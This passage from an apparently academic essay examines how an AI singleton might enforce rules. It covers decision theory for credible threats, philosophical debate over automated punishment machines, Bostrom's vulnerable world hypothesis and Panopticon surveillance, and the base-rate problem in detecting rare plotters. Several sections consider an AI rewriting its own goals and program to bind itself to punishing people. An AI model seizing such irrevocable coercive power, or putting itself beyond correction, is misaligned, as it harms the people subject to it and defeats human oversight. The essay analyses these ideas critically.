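The second conclusion may be less of an obstacle for an AI. Its designers could give it a desire for retribution from the start, or it could add one without years of re-education if it could edit its own goals. It would then have Kavka's reason not to remove the desire later. Lewis notes that automatic retaliation avoids the paradox because nobody needs to form the intention to retaliate. Whether it is morally permissible to build such a machine is a separate question.

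### Is it rational to carry out a rational threat?

The philosopher David Gauthier argued in 1984 that if it is rational to adopt the intention to retaliate, it is also rational to carry it out. Lewis quotes him as saying that such actions "result from rational intentions and so are rational." On this view, a rational singleton would need no machine and no corruption to carry out its threats. It could decide to punish violations, and would be acting rationally when it punished them.

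Lewis thought that Gauthier had conflated two questions, because it can be right to form an intention to retaliate and still wrong to retaliate. Unfortunately, Lewis wrote, "the action that should be performed might cause the one that shouldn't." The game theorists Brams and Kilgour objected that Gauthier's calculation makes sense only when a prior commitment ensures that the threat will be carried out.

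Ten years later Gauthier (1994), in *Assure and Threaten*, withdrew much of the argument. He now compared threats with assurances. Suppose you help me with my harvest this week because I have assured you I will help with yours in two weeks. Helping you then takes work and gains me nothing. But I am still better off than if I had given no assurance, because I have had your help. A threat that fails leaves me worse off than if I had never made it, and carrying it out makes things worse still. Gauthier concluded that it is rational to keep a commitment only if keeping it leaves you better off than you would have been without it.

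A policy of making threats can pass this test, although a single failed threat does not. In the two-move game, the singleton gets −1 by punishing, and would have had 0 if it had never threatened anyone. But suppose it threatens 100 subjects and 98 obey. It gains 196 units from those who obey and loses 2 by punishing the others, for a total of 194, compared with 0 if it had no policy and everyone violated.

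Gauthier counts the benefits that the policy has already brought as well as those still to come. His rational enforcer would therefore punish the last subject in Selten's line, while an enforcer concerned only with its reputation would let that subject off. But Gauthier's enforcer would not carry out what he calls an apocalyptic threat, one that would lose it more, if executed, than the policy has gained. Since it knows this in advance, it can't sincerely make such a threat either. Gauthier's revised theory could support long prison sentences for violators, but not Kahn's machine.

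### Causal and updateless decision theory

This dispute continues in decision theory, the study of how a rational agent should choose. An agent that follows causal decision theory picks the act that seems to have the best consequences from that moment on. Leaving reputation aside, punishing a violation that has already happened has only downsides, so the agent doesn't punish.

Theories developed largely by people interested in AI lead to a different answer. An agent that follows updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, chooses the policy that would have looked best before it knew what had happened, and acts on it even when things have gone badly. Functional decision theory, which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares set out in 2017, is closely related. An agent that follows it treats its choice as the output of a procedure that others may be able to predict, and picks the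 output that leads to the best results, counting the effects of those predictions.

Suppose that most subjects predict the singleton's behaviour correctly. Under a policy of letting violations pass, the singleton gets 0 from each subject. Under a policy of punishing them, it gets 2 from each subject who obeys and −1 from each who violates anyway, which is better on average if fewer than two-thirds violate. An updateless singleton therefore adopts the punishing policy. When someone does violate, it carries out the punishment and accepts the loss of 1, although it can see that this particular punishment gains nothing.

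The two approaches give different answers to Kavka's toxin puzzle, which Gauthier discusses and which involves no punishment. A rich scholar who is very good at reading intentions will pay you a million dollars at midnight if you then intend to drink a toxin at eight the next morning. The toxin would make you ill for a day. By morning you either have the money or you don't, and drinking can't change that, so a causal decision theorist won't drink. But anyone who knows she won't drink can't form the intention at midnight, so she gets nothing. An updateless agent gets the million and drinks the toxin. Gauthier also thinks you should drink it.

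Gauthier and the updateless agent disagree about apocalyptic threats. The updateless agent makes such a threat if the chance of failure looks small enough beforehand, and carries it out if deterrence fails. Gauthier's objection to his own earlier view also applies to this agent, which persists in a course of action that it can see is leading to disaster. A defender can reply that an agent who would back out at that point could never have made the threat credible, and so would lose its protection in the far more common cases where the threat works.

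The choice of decision theory may matter less for an AI that can rewrite itself. Before anyone has broken a rule, an AI that follows causal decision theory can see that making itself always punish violations will cause subjects to obey, so by its own theory it should make the change. This reasoning applies only to subjects whose decisions the change can still influence.

A person who resolves to punish has trouble proving it, and may later change their mind. Gauthier imagines making sure that you drink the toxin by having yourself tied to a couch, with a tube in your mouth and a time lock on the vial. An AI could bind itself in a similar way by changing its own program and publishing the result for its subjects to inspect. The subjects would need to be sure that the published program was the one running, and to understand it well enough to predict what it would do, which is difficult with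 a large neural network. They would also have to trust the AI to keep that program. Nobody under a singleton is strong enough to stop it from changing the program back, so only the goals it gave itself would hold it to the commitment.

### Subjects who ignore threats

Subjects can adopt policies too. Suppose a subject will break the rule whatever the singleton threatens, and the singleton knows this. Punishing her gives the singleton −1 instead of 0, so it has no reason to threaten her. She then gets 0.5 instead of 0. Gauthier suggests that the rational response to someone who makes threats may be "a policy of threat resistance", and that threats might be pointless in a world of fully rational people.

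This reasoning is most convincing for extortion. Kidnappers take hostages because some families pay. If kidnappers knew that a particular family would never pay, they would have no financial reason to take its children, and the family would be better off than one that pays.

It is less clear that the reasoning applies to enforcing rules, though the payoffs can look the same as in extortion. In one of Gauthier's examples, two farmers share the upkeep of a lane. One decides to stop contributing, knowing that the other needs the lane and will maintain it alone if necessary. The second farmer threatens to let it fall into ruin. Like an extortionist, he threatens to do something that would hurt them both to get his way, but many people would say he is standing up for a fair arrangement.

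One test of whether subjects should ignore a singleton's threats is whether they would be better off if they all did so and the singleton gave up. Suppose that each of 100 subjects gains 0.5 units by breaking a rule, and that each violation takes 0.02 units from each of the other 99. If they all violate, each gains 0.5 and loses 1.98, so they would all be better off if everyone obeyed. A subject who expects people like her to reach the same policy by the same reasoning should want that policy to be obedience. If the singleton instead demands 0.5 units of tribute from each subject and gives nothing in return, they all gain by refusing. By this test, ignoring threats makes sense against a singleton that exploits its subjects, but not against one that protects them from each other.

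A selfish subject might still hope to be the only one who ignores threats while everybody else obeys. The singleton has good reason not to excuse her, because if it excused anyone who seemed immune to threats, other subjects would start pretending to be immune. It may also have committed itself before she chose her policy, in which case ignoring the threat only gets her punished. If both sides make commitments they can't undo, each without knowing of the other's, the violation and the punishment both happen, which is the worst result in the table for both sides.

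People can rarely convince others that they will ignore all threats. AI subjects might do so more easily if they could publish their own programs. Punishment would then be a less dependable way to control them, but ignoring threats would not protect them from prevention.

### What happens after a mistake

A singleton that can't withdraw a threat will carry it out even when it has made a mistake. Kahn mentioned coding errors as an important technical problem for the doomsday machine, and a faulty sensor could also set one off.

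How much this matters depends mostly on the sanction. Suppose that without a binding threat there is a 1 per cent chance each year of a violation that does 100 units of harm, and that the threat reduces this to 0.1 per cent. It prevents 0.9 units of expected harm a year. If the sanction itself does 100 units of harm, punishing real violations costs 0.1 units a year on average, and the commitment is worth making only if the yearly chance of a mistaken punishment is below 0.8 per cent. If the sanction does 1 unit of harm, the commitment is worth making even when that chance is almost 90 per cent. (The calculation treats harm to an innocent person like any other harm, which many people would reject.)

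A singleton bound only by its own reasoning can correct itself more easily than one that has handed the decision to a machine like Kahn's. Even Gauthier's earlier theory did not require people to act on an intention in circumstances quite different from those they had in mind when they formed it. A singleton that intended to punish weapon builders could therefore release someone if it discovered that she had built a water pump.

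If an automatic punisher will stop under some condition, real violators have a reason to meet or fake that condition. Engineers could design the punisher to ignore pleas, bribes and counter-threats but stop when it receives proof that no violation took place. A weapon builder would then concentrate on forging that proof.

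## Is it permissible to build a machine that punishes?

A singleton could make its threats believable by leaving punishment to a machine that nobody can stop, but building one might still be wrong. Philosophers took up this question mainly because they hoped the answer would explain why ordinary punishment is permissible.

In *The Justification of Deterrent Violence* (1990), Daniel Farrell calls such a machine an automated retaliation device. Its owner programs it to retaliate against certain acts, and once it is in place, nobody can switch it off for a set period. Unlike Kahn's doomsday machine, it can impose penalties of any size.

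### Alexander's satellite

In *The Doomsday Machine*, Lawrence Alexander (1980) imagines a satellite that detects every crime and the criminal's state of mind. The law forbids only clear violations of other people's moral rights, and everyone knows about the satellite. If someone commits a crime knowingly and without an excuse, the satellite disintegrates them, whether the crime is murder or overparking. No official can intervene, even out of mercy.

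Most people think hanging pickpockets is excessive, so the satellite should seem excessive too. But Alexander compares the satellite with private precautions. In one case, a burglar phones a homeowner to say that he is coming and that his weak heart may fail if he has to search for the valuables. The owner hides them on a high shelf anyway, and the burglar dies. In another, a thief announces that he will try to cross a castle moat although he can't swim. Few people think the owners must leave the valuables in plain sight or drain the moat.

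Alexander looks for a morally important difference between these cases and the satellite. The certainty of harm doesn't seem to matter, since the moat would be no worse if one thief in three could swim it. The timing doesn't seem to matter either, because the owner could keep snakes whose venom takes a year to kill. The harm also doesn't have to stop the theft. A bomb inside a diamond, with a clear notice attached, would destroy the diamond along with the thief, so it protects the diamond only by frightening people.

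He concludes that punishment serves two separate purposes. One is retribution, which gives wrongdoers what they deserve and so must be proportionate to their guilt. He calls the other prevention, although he mostly means deterrence. He writes that punishment for this purpose is more like "placing valuables in a safe or locking a door". It doesn't have to be proportionate, but the violator must have had no right to do the act and must have had adequate notice of the penalty.

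Alexander applies this reasoning to a case in which five hundred sunbathers are trespassing on a courthouse lawn, and carrying them off would exhaust the sheriff or use up the town's budget. Alexander thinks the sheriff is permitted to put an automatic machine gun on the roof, announce that it will start firing at the lawn in five minutes, and leave.

The supporting argument is that adults may gamble away things they would otherwise deserve to keep, as long as the gamble is fair. A severe penalty makes crime a bad gamble, but the gamble is still fair if people have proper notice of the penalty, so a criminal who takes it and loses has no grounds for complaint.

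A singleton could easily give everyone notice, but it would find it harder to ensure that its rules forbid only what nobody has a right to do. Alexander stipulates that his satellite's rules meet this condition. He admits that broad rules cause trouble. A speed bump, for example, jolts a driver taking a sick passenger to hospital as hard as it jolts any other speeder. He is also unsure about people who break a rule because they mistakenly believe they have a duty to.

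### Does the penalty have to fit the violation?

Farrell calls it a "very odd" view that people may program these devices to kill in response to any act of aggression, even after a warning. He thinks the same limits apply as in self-defence, where the harm a defender may do depends on how serious the attack is.

Carlos Nino (1986) replies to Alexander in *Does Consent Override Proportionality?*, arguing that the thief in the moat causes his own death because he performs the last voluntary act before it. In ordinary punishment, judges and prison guards act after the offender, so they cause the harm and have to justify it. The satellite resembles the moat in that no official acts after the crime. But Nino points out that the satellite is a public device, and a state has no reason to create devices that leave society suffering more harm than before. On this test, a satellite that killed ten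 people a year for overparking would have to prevent harm at least as bad as ten deaths.

Nino's test is based on total harm, so it doesn't guarantee a proportionate penalty for each violator. He accepts that a fairly harsh penalty for a petty offence could be permissible if the law prevents more harm than it causes and offenders knowingly accept the risk. But he rules out the death penalty and doubts that people who risk a huge penalty for a small gain are really choosing it.

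Zac Cogley (2017), in *Fortifying the Self-Defense Justification of Punishment*, still requires punishment to be proportionate. He allows that an owner might build a shark-filled moat around his roses. But if the owner finds a thief crossing the bridge, he may not push the thief in, even if that is the only way to save the roses. Cogley also requires punishment to be necessary. If a $500 fine for arson deters as many people as a $1,000 fine, the state may impose only the smaller one.

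This second requirement would restrict a singleton more than it restricts a state. When detection is nearly certain, light sanctions deter most people, so sanctions heavier than that, plus a margin for error, would hurt violators without protecting anyone. Better surveillance would therefore make it harder for the singleton to justify severe punishment as self-defence.

Alexander objects that proportionality would leave people powerless against a wrongdoer whom no proportionate penalty can deter. This is a serious problem for a householder or a town sheriff, but less so for a singleton that can take away the wrongdoer's weapon before she finishes building it.

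### From the right to threaten to the right to punish

It is natural to think that a state may threaten a punishment because it would be entitled to impose it. Warren Quinn (1985), in *The Right to Threaten and the Right to Punish*, argues in the opposite direction:

1. People have a right to protect themselves against crime.
2. This right allows them to set up a real threat of punishment.
3. Since placing someone under the threat did not violate her rights, punishing her when she ignores it does not violate them either.

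As Cogley explains, Quinn argues that people would be entitled to use "auto-retaliators", devices that identify and punish lawbreakers mechanically. Quinn also argues that a system of punishment run by human beings is morally equivalent to using these devices.

Farrell approaches the same problem through a series of principles. In plain words, the first three are:

- **P1:** If someone's deliberate wrongdoing forces another person to choose between harming him and being harmed, she may harm him, as long as the harm is roughly proportional to what she would otherwise suffer.
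- **P2:** If making and enforcing threats would make someone safer from unjust attack, she may do both, as long as what she threatens is proportional to what she is trying to prevent.
- **P3:** If installing an automated retaliation device would reduce someone's risk of unjust harm, she may install it, as long as its penalties stay within certain limits.

P1 covers ordinary self-defence and some punishment. If other people see an attack go unpunished, they may attack the same victim, so the attacker has made her less safe. Under P1, she may punish him only enough to restore her earlier level of safety. In Farrell's example, this justifies six months of imprisonment, although deterring a second attack would take two years, the penalty the victim threatened. If she may imprison him for the other eighteen months, it must be partly because she warned him.

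P3 is attractive because installing a device doesn't in itself hurt anyone. It makes innocent people less likely to be attacked and raises the risk of suffering only for those who attack. Since they have no right to attack, the device takes away nothing they were entitled to.

### One decision or two

Farrell disagrees with Quinn and Alexander about what follows from this. Someone who installs a device decides once and can no longer control the punishment, whereas someone who makes an ordinary threat must decide again whether to punish when a violator ignores it. Even if she was right to make the threat, she may not be right to carry it out.

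Farrell illustrates this with a woman and a man on a desert island. She threatens to kill him if he attacks her. He attacks and fails, and then has a complete change of heart. She has conclusive evidence that he will never attack anyone again, and there is nobody else to deter. A device that carried out her threat automatically would still kill him, and Farrell accepts that she could have been right to install one. But if she still has a choice, killing him would not protect her. She could justify it only by saying that he deserves to die.

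Farrell thinks that people may usually carry out justified threats. If a threatener lets a violation pass, others may stop believing her, which puts her in more danger. The violator might reply that the threatener brought this danger on herself, since her credibility is at stake only because she made the threat. Farrell answers that if good people could make threats but never enforce them, they would lose their protection the first time somebody defied them. Enforcement is part of a strategy that moves the risk of harm from innocent people to those who attack them.

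Cogley has a related objection to Quinn. As Quinn admits, people who install a device foresee that it will harm violators but don't intend the harm. Officials who punish do intend it, so even if the device is permissible, it doesn't follow that ordinary punishment is.

These objections count against using the device to justify human punishment, but they don't show that it would be wrong to build the device, and a singleton might really build one. If Farrell is right, the machine may kill the reformed attacker although its owner could not rightly do so herself. Alexander noticed a similar problem. He left open whether people may impose disproportionate punishments by their own decision, but thought that if they may not, they have a reason to leave the task to "monsters or Doomsday Machines".

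### Is an AI enforcer the device or its owner?

If an AI enforcer has made itself unable to leave violations unpunished, it is like the satellite, and its decision to bind itself is what needs justifying. If it can still reconsider, it is like the woman on the island, and it needs a reason for each punishment at the time it punishes.

Farrell's defence of P3 assumes, in a footnote, that an ordinary threat is unavailable, for instance because it would not work. A singleton whose subjects already believe its threats could not rely on this defence. By binding itself to punish, it would lose the chance to spare people like the reformed attacker and gain little safety. It would have a better case where ordinary threats are hard to believe, such as a threat to use a weapon that would leave nobody to deter.

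Nino's point about causes also counts against treating an AI like a moat. Unlike the water in a moat, an AI that weighs the evidence, interprets the rule and orders a punishment arguably performs a voluntary act after the violator's. If so, the AI causes the harm, as a judge does, and has to justify it.

Farrell's island is also unusual because nobody is watching. A singleton has billions of subjects, so it would nearly always have some reason to punish even a violator who had completely reformed, but it would then be hurting her to influence other people.

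### Using one person to deter others

Immanuel Kant held that people must treat each other as ends in themselves and never merely as means. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Punishment* (2001) describes the resulting objection that deterrent punishment uses the offender as a tool for some social good. One reply is that a state doesn't treat people merely as means if it punishes only those who choose to break the law. Kant thought that once a court has found someone guilty, it may consider what good the punishment might do.

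Cogley's comparison with quarantine shows why the objection is hard to dismiss. A prison meant to deter people works only if they would hate to be there, whereas a quarantine works equally well if the rooms are pleasant. A state that uses prison to deter is therefore choosing the harm as its method.

Quinn accepted part of the objection. Michael Otsuka's *Quinn on punishment and using persons as means* (1996) reports that Quinn did not think the right of self-protection could justify punishing an attacker solely because this deters others. Otsuka argues that the right Quinn starts from does allow a victim to punish her attacker to deter other people, and allows officials to do the same to protect the rights of others.

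P1 supports Otsuka's conclusion when other people would copy a weapon builder who went unpunished. She has then created part of the danger, and punishing her reduces the part for which she is responsible. P1 gives no support if the others were just as likely to build weapons before she started, because the singleton would then be using her to make everyone safer than they were before her violation.

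Nino argues that someone who knowingly breaks a rule consents to the legal consequences attached to it, so the state doesn't use her merely as a means by punishing her. This argument is less convincing under a singleton, because people who object to its penalties can't leave for another jurisdiction, as people who object to one country's penalties sometimes can.

An enforcer that cared only about reducing harm might go further and punish the innocent. The philosopher David Boonin imagines a state that also punishes offenders' children, saving five innocent people for every child it harms. Cogley replies that self-defence allows people to shift harm only onto those to blame for it. In an example he borrows from Deirdre Golash, the cellmate of the murderer Charles Manson threatens your life. You may not kill Manson to distract the cellmate, because Manson is not to blame for the threat.

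### Threatening what it would be wrong to do

Suppose some punishment is too harsh to impose. The singleton might still want to threaten it, because a threat that works never has to be carried out. Many philosophers have held that it is wrong even to intend to do what one knows to be wrong, a view Kavka called the Wrongful Intentions Principle. Critics of nuclear deterrence used similar reasoning to argue that it was wrong to threaten to launch the missiles if it would be wrong to launch them. Kavka, however, thought forming such an intention could sometimes be right.

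Claire Finkelstein and Leo Katz (2008) give a more everyday example in *Contrived Defenses and Deterrent Threats*. A householder normally may not kill someone merely to protect property, but perhaps may threaten to. They ask whether an otherwise wrong step can be permissible because it is part of a good plan.

Finkelstein and Katz compare this with people who arrange their own excuses, such as a man who has himself hypnotised so that he will murder his wife in a trance. The traditional legal answer is to hold him responsible for the earlier, deliberate act, after which he is like a "bullet in flight". They find difficulties with this answer, such as showing that the earlier act was the legal cause of the death. But the answer suggests that a singleton can't escape responsibility for a wrongful punishment by arranging for a machine to carry it out later.

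Unlike the husband, who wants his wife to die, the singleton hopes that the machine will never have to punish anyone. This difference strongly supports building the machine if it would deter nearly everyone, but supports it much less if the singleton expects many people to violate the rule anyway. Bluffing would avoid the problem, but an AI that had published its program to make its threats credible could not easily bluff.

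### MacIntosh's case for robot enforcement

The philosopher Duncan MacIntosh (2014) thinks people should automate law enforcement as far as they can. *Firing, Forgetting and How Rule-of-Law-Values Require Automation* argues that the rule of law is supposed to apply the same principles impartially to everyone, but human officials are biased, weak-willed and easily exhausted. MacIntosh argues that engineers could design robots without these failings, and that robots could also carry out necessary killings that would traumatise a human being. He even suggests that it can be right to arrange for a machine to do what it would be wrong to do oneself, and gives the doomsday machine as an example.

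MacIntosh considers the objection that carrying out a decision can teach people that it was wrong. Someone who plans to kill in the name of justice may find that he can't go through with it, and conclude that justice requires something else. A machine that never reconsiders removes this chance. MacIntosh replies that many decisions offer no such lesson, and that people can learn afterwards by interviewing witnesses and relatives. That is a reasonable answer for a fine, which the singleton can repay, but it doesn't help anyone the machine has already killed.

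MacIntosh also assumes that the machines will mostly be used justly. He argues that only a fairly just society could become rich and capable enough to build them, and says he would withdraw his whole case if he didn't expect such societies to be the main users. A singleton could be unjust, since Bostrom's definition covers a world dictatorship as well as a democratic republic.

At the end of the paper, MacIntosh reconsiders whether law consists of clear rules, and suggests it may be more like a continuing argument about how to apply ambiguous ones. He thinks machines might still be able to judge cases, because several verdicts are often plausible. A machine could pick one at random, build a legal argument for it, and reach a result as acceptable as a human judge's.

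But this conflicts with Alexander's requirement of notice. If a rule against weapon parts could be read in two ways, someone building an unusual water pump wouldn't learn which reading the machine had picked until it punished her.

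## How surveillance and interception prevent violations

Alexander's satellite would punish every murderer, but it would not stop one willing to die. The main argument for prevention is that a few people like that might one day be able to destroy civilization.

### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls drawn so far have been white (beneficial inventions), and some have been grey (inventions with mixed or moderately harmful effects). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Nobody has invented such a technology yet, but once someone does, it cannot be uninvented.

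Bostrom's main example is a version of history in which nuclear weapons are easy to make. A real atomic bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. He asks what would have happened if the physicist Leo Szilard, who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, had discovered that a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery were enough. Before long, any science student could have built a bomb. Bostrom expects that nihilists, extortionists and people acting out of curiosity would have destroyed many cities.

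Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, people will eventually gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from breaking the law, no institution can reliably solve global coordination problems, and people have a wide range of motives. He defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. He considers the hypothesis an open question, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false.

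The apocalyptic residual is the group of people whom no punishment deters, even when capture is certain. Bostrom finds it plausible that it includes more than one person in a million, which is more than 8,200 people in a population of 8.2 billion. Even if a singleton deterred everyone else, it could still face that many attempts to destroy a city.

Punishment is useless against a violation that would leave nobody to do the punishing. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) mentions the exotic example of false vacuum decay, a speculative process in which a bubble expands at the speed of light and destroys all particles it reaches. If someone could trigger it, the only useful enforcement would be to stop them beforehand.

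Bostrom thinks some dangerous acts can be punished rather than prevented. He imagines global warming several times worse than the real one, in which billions of people each do a little of the damage. Dangerous levels of emissions take time to build up, so governments can penalise polluters afterwards, and it doesn't matter much if a few escape punishment. A singleton could sensibly punish polluters but intercept bomb-makers before they act.

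Interception would have to be extremely reliable, though. If 8,200 people each try to destroy a city and the singleton stops 99 per cent of them, 82 cities are lost. To lose only about one city on average, it has to stop 99.99 per cent. If a single success would kill everyone, and the attempts are independent, the singleton can miss no more than about one attempt in 78,000 on average to give humanity a 90 per cent chance of survival.

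### Doubts about the hypothesis

The economist Robin Hanson responded to an early version of the paper in *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias. He knew that many people in the technology industry believed small groups were becoming able to do more and more damage with guns, germs, planes or computer hacking, but he had never seen anyone show this with a data series. He later added a comment from the researcher Anders Sandberg, who had found no strong trend in the damage that small actors can do. Sandberg had looked at an index of how lethal weapons are in theory. The index rose dramatically up to the hydrogen bomb, but the AK-47 rifle and nuclear weapons were about equally lethal per dollar, and the heavier weapons needed large support teams.

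Hanson also worried that extreme cases make bad law. It is hard to weigh an unlikely disaster that stronger government would prevent against an unlikely disaster it would cause.

The lack of a trend is good evidence that mass destruction is not steadily becoming easier, but it is weaker evidence against a single surprising discovery, which is all that Bostrom's argument requires. *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Nielsen, 2023) describes a planet with an atmosphere of carbon dioxide and sands made of magnesium grains, each with a thin protective coating. Its inhabitants would never have seen a fire, and the idea of one would have seemed absurd until they understood enough chemistry. One of them could then use a little oxygen and an intense spark to start a blaze that fed on the sand and the air and consumed everything in its path.

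Nielsen calls such things "recipes for ruin", and thinks that whether people believe they exist shapes much of what they think about catastrophic risk. The opposite view, which he calls the friendly world hypothesis, is that humanity is extremely unlikely to acquire capabilities that make its destruction nearly inevitable, even without stronger policing. He doesn't claim to know which is true. People find most dangerous new weapons by using a better understanding of nature to direct their search, so the fact that nobody has stumbled on an easy one is only weak evidence that none exists.

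Surveillance may also create more of the people it is supposed to stop. In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, the astronomer Milan Ćirković proposes that totalitarianism radicalises a significant part of the apocalyptic residual, the people who would destroy civilisation if they could. He names the effect after Ye Wenjie, an astrophysicist in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who sees Red Guards beat her father to death during China's Cultural Revolution. She comes to despise humanity and invites aliens to invade the Earth. If worldwide surveillance gradually turned into totalitarian rule, it would radicalise more people, and their plots would seem to justify still more surveillance.

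Ćirković cites scholars of totalitarianism on the nihilism it breeds, but his central case is fictional and he doesn't estimate the size of the effect. The effect would have to be large to outweigh the benefits of a very reliable system. If surveillance led to ten times as many attempts, a singleton that stopped 99.99 per cent of them would lose about eight cities instead of one, which is terrible but far better than losing thousands.

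He would rather shrink the residual through deradicalisation. Bostrom expects little from this against weapons that anyone can make, and guesses that halving the residual would reduce the risk by about 5 or 10 per cent. Nobody knows in advance whether a new weapon would let one person kill a million people or everyone alive, and for many possible weapons, half the residual would still be more than enough to cause a catastrophe.

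### Observing, classifying and intervening

To prevent violations, a singleton has to observe what its subjects are doing, classify it as harmless or dangerous, and intervene in time. Bostrom illustrates this with an imaginary system he calls the High-tech Panopticon, a name that recalls Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison in which one guard could watch any inmate.

In Bostrom's scenario, everyone wears a device around the neck with the deliberately Orwellian name "freedom tag." Its cameras and microphones point in several directions, and it continuously uploads encrypted video and sound. People may take it off only in places that have enough other sensors, including most buildings and vehicles. Encrypting messages would not hide a plot, because the authorities could see what people typed and what appeared on their screens.

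AI programs interpret the recordings as they arrive, looking at the wearer's hand movements, nearby objects and other clues. If something looks suspicious, the system sends the feed to a monitoring station, where a human officer watches and listens. In one variation, the system sends an anonymised feed to 100 randomly chosen citizens, and the authorities see it only if at least ten of them vote to investigate.

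The officer can speak to the wearer, ask for an explanation or a better view, or send an inspector, a police unit or a drone. Most people would presumably explain themselves or stop. Bostrom reserves arrest and other penalties for the small fraction who carry on after repeated warnings.

He calculates that at about $140 per person per year, the system could monitor the whole world for less than 1 per cent of world output. For 8.2 billion people, that is about $1.15 trillion a year. He thinks it might even save money by nearly eliminating many ordinary crimes and so cutting much of the cost of police, courts and prisons.

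Parts of such a system already exist. According to Schneier on Security's *AI Surveillance and Social Progress* (2026), China has over 600 million surveillance cameras, and AI increasingly powers them. Schneier on Security's *The Realities of AI Video Surveillance* (2026) notes that AI can now answer questions about video footage asked in ordinary language. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) says that the cost and labour required for mass surveillance have fallen dramatically, and warns that governments use it for "anticipatory repression" of their opponents.

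Fast enforcement does not always prevent violations. The first of the Schneier posts predicts systems that could enforce any rule the way speed cameras enforce speed limits, fining people on the spot. A driver who is fined instantly has still driven too fast. Such a system could deter speeding very well, but it would not stop a bomber who doesn't care about losing money.

According to Bostrom, whether interception is feasible depends on how long it takes to use the technology destructively, how observable the necessary actions are, and whether the authorities can distinguish them from behaviour they don't want to prohibit. The weapon builder in the running example needs a month, so if the singleton recognises her project after three weeks, it has a week to reach her. If she could finish in an hour, it would need to recognise the project within minutes and have someone nearby. If she worked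 where no sensor could detect her, or if her parts looked exactly like those of a water pump, even a month might not be long enough to stop her.

The singleton also needs the system in place before the danger appears. A reliable worldwide network would take many years to build, but a dangerous discovery might be used within hours or days of its publication. Bostrom suggests building the network in advance and keeping it mostly on standby, although he accepts that this would make oppression easier for anyone who later took control of it.

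### One plotter in a million

When plotters are rare, even an accurate classifier can flag far more innocent people than plotters. Suppose that 8,200 of the world's 8.2 billion people are plotting to destroy a city, and that a detector flags 99 per cent of them and 0.1 per cent of everyone else. The singleton then has a list of about 8,100 plotters and 8.2 million innocent people, or roughly 1,000 innocent people for every plotter.

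Let r be the share of plotters in the population, h the share of plotters whom the detector flags, and f the share of innocent people whom it flags by mistake. The chance that a flagged person is really a plotter is

hr / (hr + f(1 − r))

With the numbers above, that is about 0.1 per cent. Raising h hardly helps, since even a perfect detector would add only 82 plotters to the list. (Those 82 matter enormously for other reasons.) Almost everything depends on f:

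| Share of innocent people flagged | Innocent people flagged | Innocent people per plotter |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 8.2 million | about 1,000 |
| 0.01% | 820,000 | about 100 |
| 0.0001% | 8,200 | about 1 |

Bostrom imagines that after bombs had ruined a few great cities, the public would strongly support locking up a hundred innocent people for every genuine plotter. Whether or not that would be right, to reach that ratio the detector would need a false-alarm rate near 0.01 per cent, a tenth of the rate in the example, and the singleton would still be holding more than 800,000 innocent people. He also mentions a policy of detaining anyone with more than a 1 per cent chance of attempting such an attack. A person flagged by the detector in the example would fall below that threshold.

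The problem is worst for the rarest violations, which are often the ones a singleton has the most reason to prevent. If one person in a hundred were about to steal something, the same detector would give about ten correct alarms for every false one.

How much a false alarm matters depends on the response to it. In the Panopticon, a flag at first only prompts an officer to look at a screen. Suppose this review keeps 99 per cent of the plotters on the list and clears 99.9 per cent of the innocent people. About 8,000 plotters and 8,200 innocent people would remain. The singleton could then send an inspector to each of them, and about half the visits would be to plotters.

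That calculation optimistically assumes that the two checks make unrelated mistakes. If the software mistakes a chemist's legal equipment for a weapon, the officer may well do the same. The calculation also assumes that the detector judges each person only once. If it wrongly flagged a random 0.1 per cent of people every day, about 30 per cent of the population would be flagged at least once a year. Reviewing 8.2 million flags a day, at ten minutes each, would take about 170,000 officers on eight-hour shifts. A world authority could probably afford that, but its officers would spend nearly all their time looking at harmless people, and might stop checking carefully.

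Some real systems have much lower false-alarm rates than 0.1 per cent. The Metropolitan Police in London says that more than three million faces passed its live facial recognition cameras in a year, with 12 false alerts, or about 0.0004 per cent. None of them led to an arrest. At the same rate, one scan of everybody in the world would produce about 33,000 false alerts, or four for every plotter. The mistakes may affect some ethnic groups more than others. The BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'* reports that eight out of 10 false alerts in a report by the same force involved people from black ethnic backgrounds, although the force said that the sample was very small.

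Even an accurate system's alerts can all be false if there is hardly anyone for it to find. The campaign group Big Brother Watch reports in *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026) that a British Transport Police trial scanned over 330,000 faces at busy London stations and produced one alert, which was false.

These cameras also have a much easier task than the Panopticon would. They compare faces with pictures of people the police already want to find, whereas the Panopticon would have to work out what someone is going to do. AI can fail even at recognising objects, and 404 Media reports that AI weapon detectors in American schools have mistaken notebooks for weapons and missed actual weapons.

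### Acting on a warning

A correct warning prevents a violation only if someone acts on it. In June 2025, staff at OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, flagged a user's account for interactions that described gun violence. About a dozen of them debated whether to alert the authorities and decided not to, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI banned the account. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026) reports that the company told the police about users only when there was an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others, and that it had not identified credible or imminent planning in this case. In February 2026, the user killed eight people in British Columbia.

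OpenAI had recognised a danger of some kind, but it only cut off the shooter's access to a chatbot. Soon afterwards, the company said it would have referred the messages to the police under its revised policies, according to Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *OpenAI says recent policy changes would have flagged Tumbler Ridge shooter's messages* (2026). It made more than 200 referrals in the third quarter of 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026). OpenAI gave no breakdown of that figure, so outsiders can't tell how many of the people referred would have hurt anyone.

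With hindsight the old threshold looks too high. But people who describe violence to a chatbot and never harm anybody vastly outnumber future killers, so even a slightly lower threshold would flag many more harmless people. A singleton would face the same choice about every kind of warning it received. It could make the choice easier by keeping its first response mild, as the Panopticon does by asking for an explanation.

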